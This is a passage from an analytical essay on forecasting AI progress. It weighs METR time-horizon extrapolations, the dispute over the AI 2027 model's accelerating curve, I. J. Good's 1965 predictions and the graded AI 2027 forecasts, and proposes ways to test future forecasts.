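| 12 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 18 | 860 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 30 | 8,700 hours | 3.6 million hours |
| 36 | 28,000 hours | infinite |

One forecaster expects that after two years AI will complete tasks that take a person about 16 months of full-time work, and the other expects tasks that take more than 18 years. Their forecasts for the six-month point differ by only about 5%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so measuring one model at six months could not show which forecast was more accurate.

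The second forecast reaches infinity at month 36 because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling times (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.916 + …) add up to 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months. A forecaster would expect the doublings to get shorter if they think a one-year project needs few skills that a one-month project doesn't, but would keep the doubling time fixed if they think every doubling requires new skills that are as hard to acquire as the last.

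### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal examined the AI 2027 model's code and pointed out that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. They drew most of their inputs from ranges, but fixed this one at exactly 10% and didn't explain why.

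With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, however capable AI is at the start. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, as Lifland assumed, or about 20,000 working hours. Without counting AI's help with research, the curve reaches that horizon from 15 minutes in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, adds only about eight months. With a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, it would add more than 13 years.

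titotal accepted that an equation can be useful for a while even if it eventually fails, but wanted a reason to prefer this one. To show how little the data could decide, he fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, and the fits were almost equally good. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for the same year.

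titotal also applied the rule for AI's contribution to research to past years. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped up the research by 3 to 30%. The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and started from dates the forecasters had entered themselves.

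### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical results, and they dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They also agreed that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They think going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

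The forecasters argued that excluding every factor without good data would exclude some of the most important ones, and that their model was the least bad available. By then, an updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, and still put the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 at about 25 to 40%. The forecasters said that someone who rejected the model's built-in acceleration but accepted the rest would still get a chance of over 10%.

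Others disagreed about what to expect of such a model. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying the code. Another defender thought people should treat the model only as a check that the scenario didn't contradict reasonable assumptions.

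titotal is right that eleven data points can't choose between these curves. Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that removing the acceleration is also a choice, because it assumes that every doubling is equally hard. But their reason for the acceleration is a conceptual argument about what long tasks have in common, much like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Anyone who saw only the resulting distribution of dates could easily have taken it for a finding from METR's data. The published code did let critics locate the assumption and change it, which they can rarely do with an argument in prose.

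### Questions and answers

A conceptual argument can show what an intelligence explosion would need, but not when it would happen. METR's trend gives a time horizon for November 2027. To predict whether AI research will sustain its own acceleration by then, a forecaster must also decide what level of ability would be enough. In 2025, Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, while Jurkovic required six weeks. At a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, this 80-fold difference amounts to 28 months. Both used the same data but disagreed about what a researcher's coding work requires.

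Quantitative forecasts and conceptual arguments can also be shown to be wrong in different ways. The forecast of 270 hours for November 2027 will have been wrong if the best public model has a horizon of 60 hours then. A critic can expose a mistake in a conceptual argument at once by finding a contradiction or a parody with the same form, like the "teaching explosion". But if nobody finds one, Good's argument can remain unrefuted however many years pass without an intelligence explosion, since it includes no date by which one should happen.

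Many forecasts also come with conditions that make them hard to refute. The August medians assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments slow down, nobody will learn whether the dates were right. Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" protects his argument in the same way. These conditions are reasonable, because a forecast of what is technically possible shouldn't fail when people choose to slow down. But forecasters who want others to score them should say in advance how large a slowdown would have to be to void the forecast.

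### When the process changes

METR's trend is open to the Lucas critique, because AI is taking over research that people used to do. Simulations are meant to handle this by including the feedback loop. The AI Futures Model included the loop, but the events of autumn 2026 still surprised its developers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed perhaps 80% of the company's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

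They then kept only the simulation runs that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration. In these runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The median date moved later when they also required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Every member of the group now thinks such a system will probably arrive in 2027.

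Filtering corrects a model with sound equations but badly set parameters. But if an equation is wrong, some of the remaining runs may match the present only because two errors cancel out, and they could diverge from reality again within months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

Their new evidence is also uncertain. Much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. At the low end, AI would account for an acceleration of about 1.2-fold, no more than the group's estimate for May. A revision of this size is therefore risky, but ignoring the only detailed outside look at the feedback loop would be worse.

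Yudkowsky's causal reasoning at least gave the right direction. But a prediction that progress will speed up is consistent with both a 1.1-fold and a tenfold acceleration, so METR's figure could hardly have surprised him. Lifland and colleagues discovered that something was wrong with their model because they had published probabilities for particular numbers.

### Escape from model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) covers mathematical models in general, including those used in economics. Thompson and Smith call the imaginary world in which a simulation is perfect "model-land". An exact answer in model-land may be a poor guide to action in the real world, so they advise people to base decisions on estimates of real quantities and to state the uncertainty.

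One way to learn how well a model describes the world is to test it repeatedly on events that its makers haven't seen. Weather forecasters do this every day, so they know how often rain follows when they announce a 70% chance of it. There is no such record for rare or unprecedented events, so people have to use expert judgement about how the model differs from the world, and say how likely something outside the model is to make the forecast wrong.

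The precision of METR's 3.6-month doubling time is mostly justified, because the figure summarises measurements of many models and an outsider found it robust. Extending the trend for two years is riskier. Even if it stays exponential, a doubling time 10% longer would give 1,800 hours instead of 2,700, and one 10% shorter would give 4,600. The precision of the February 2027 date is much less justified. That date is the median of the simulated runs that survived the filter, and there is no record of outcomes from which to judge how far off such medians tend to be.

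In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Quoting only his median, January 2030, presents a model-land number without its uncertainty. His November revision shows why the range matters, because by then he expected an AI that could also replace the researchers, probably in 2027.

Also in August, the group found it "somewhat encouraging" that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement would be more persuasive if different people had chosen the inputs independently. When the same few forecasters choose the required horizon, uplift and revenue, their general sense of when AI will arrive can influence all three.

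Writers can also express too much certainty in conceptual arguments, as Good did when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but overconfidence is easier to detect later in a numerical forecast.

### Good's predictions

Good's paper makes many predictions besides the famous one. jefftk had only seen people cite a single paragraph of it, and read the whole paper to see how its ideas had held up (*Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 2026). Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. jefftk takes this to mean that Good feared people would otherwise destroy themselves. People have survived for six decades without such a machine, but "early" is too vague for this to refute Good.

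Several of Good's other predictions are easier to judge. Nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine, so the table compares what he wrote about it with the strongest AI systems of 2026.

| Prediction of 1965 | Record so far |
|---|---|
| It will more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century | Wrong |
| It will do a vast number of operations in parallel, probably in a very large artificial neural network | Right |
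| Tiny radio transmitters and receivers might connect the parts of the network | Wrong |
| It will be very good with language | Right |
| People will train it partly by reward and punishment | Right |
| It will be easier to educate if it is partly a robot | Developers mostly managed without a body |

Good predicted how the machine would work much better than when it would arrive. Analogy with the human brain led him correctly to the neural network and the importance of language, but he had no comparable basis for a date. However, a reader who knows the AI of 2026 will notice the neural network first and may skip his long account of how groups of brain cells represent meaning, which has had little influence on today's systems.

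The missed date is also weaker evidence against Good than it looks. He said only "more probable than not", and events correctly given a 51% chance still fail to happen 49% of the time. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was also too early. This suggests that he was too optimistic, but two related guesses by one person are a very small sample.

### The predictions of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numbers with dates. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events.

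| Quantity | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's coding horizon at 80% success | a central path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
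| The same horizon | the path on the published graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

They estimated that overall progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, AI agents could book a trip but had not attracted many users. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August.

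These are good results for such a detailed forecast, but the forecasters graded themselves and had to choose how to combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gives the 65% figure, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The two rows on METR's horizon differ in a similar way, with the same measurements slightly ahead of the forecast in one and far behind it in the other. The reader who scored Hanson and Yudkowsky had to make similar judgements.

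The graded predictions come from the early part of *AI 2027*, when AI contributed little to AI research. They test extrapolations of trends in revenue, benchmarks and computing power, whereas the intelligence explosion comes in the scenario's 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events of that year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the feedback loop itself was five months ahead of the scenario, so *AI 2027* may have overestimated the pace of AI progress in general while underestimating how quickly AI's contribution to it would grow.

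Cotra's record shows how hard it is to judge a forecast before its date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra responded that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but so far the January forecast looks more accurate than Cotra's March assessment of it.

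### Few cases, and selected ones

These records can't show which way of reasoning is better, because Good's work and *AI 2027* differ in much more than method. Good worked alone in the 1960s and predicted decades ahead. *AI 2027* had five authors with years of data on language models, and the graded part covers less than a year. People also reread Good because his argument became famous, and nobody has counted the forgotten papers of the time that made similar claims.

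A collection of predictions can be even more selective. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Good's prediction and others, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years. It has categories for predictions that have failed and those still open, but none for predictions that came true. The archive shows that eminent researchers have been badly wrong about AI, but a reader can't use it to work out how often.

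A fair comparison would need a large set of predictions collected before the outcomes were known, including predictions that AI would *not* do something by a given date. Otherwise, the speed of AI progress would determine whether all the forecasters looked wise or rash.

### Using each to test the other

Some of METR's newest tasks show how a concept can guide measurement. The concept is a distinction between problems with checkable answers and research that requires judgement, and it also limits Patel's analogy with mathematics. Success on the first may not carry over to the second. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse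 than people.

People who disagree about whether AI's skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgement can now make testable forecasts. Those who expect it to could name the date by which METR's staff will find a quarter of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Doubters could predict that the share will still be close to zero when the time horizon passes 270 hours. If the doubters are right, the time horizon will be a poor guide to when AI can do research without people.

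Future measurements can also test whether doubling times are shrinking. By May 2028 the two curves in the illustration would be at 860 and 2,600 hours, a difference large enough to notice. But a 2,600-hour task takes a skilled person more than a year, and METR would need people to attempt many such tasks. Tracking the doubling time itself would provide an earlier test. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time will have fallen from 3.6 months to 2.4 by November 2027. This drop of a third is much larger than the 10% by which ErnestScribbler's corrections could change the doubling time, although a year's data will give only a rough estimate.

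If it does fall to 2.4 months, forecasters will still need to find out why. Longer tasks might require few new skills, as Lifland and Kokotajlo argued. Companies might have spent more on computing power, or AI might have sped up the research. Only the last would be a sign of an intelligence explosion, and to recognise it, someone would have to measure how fast the same research goes with and without AI.
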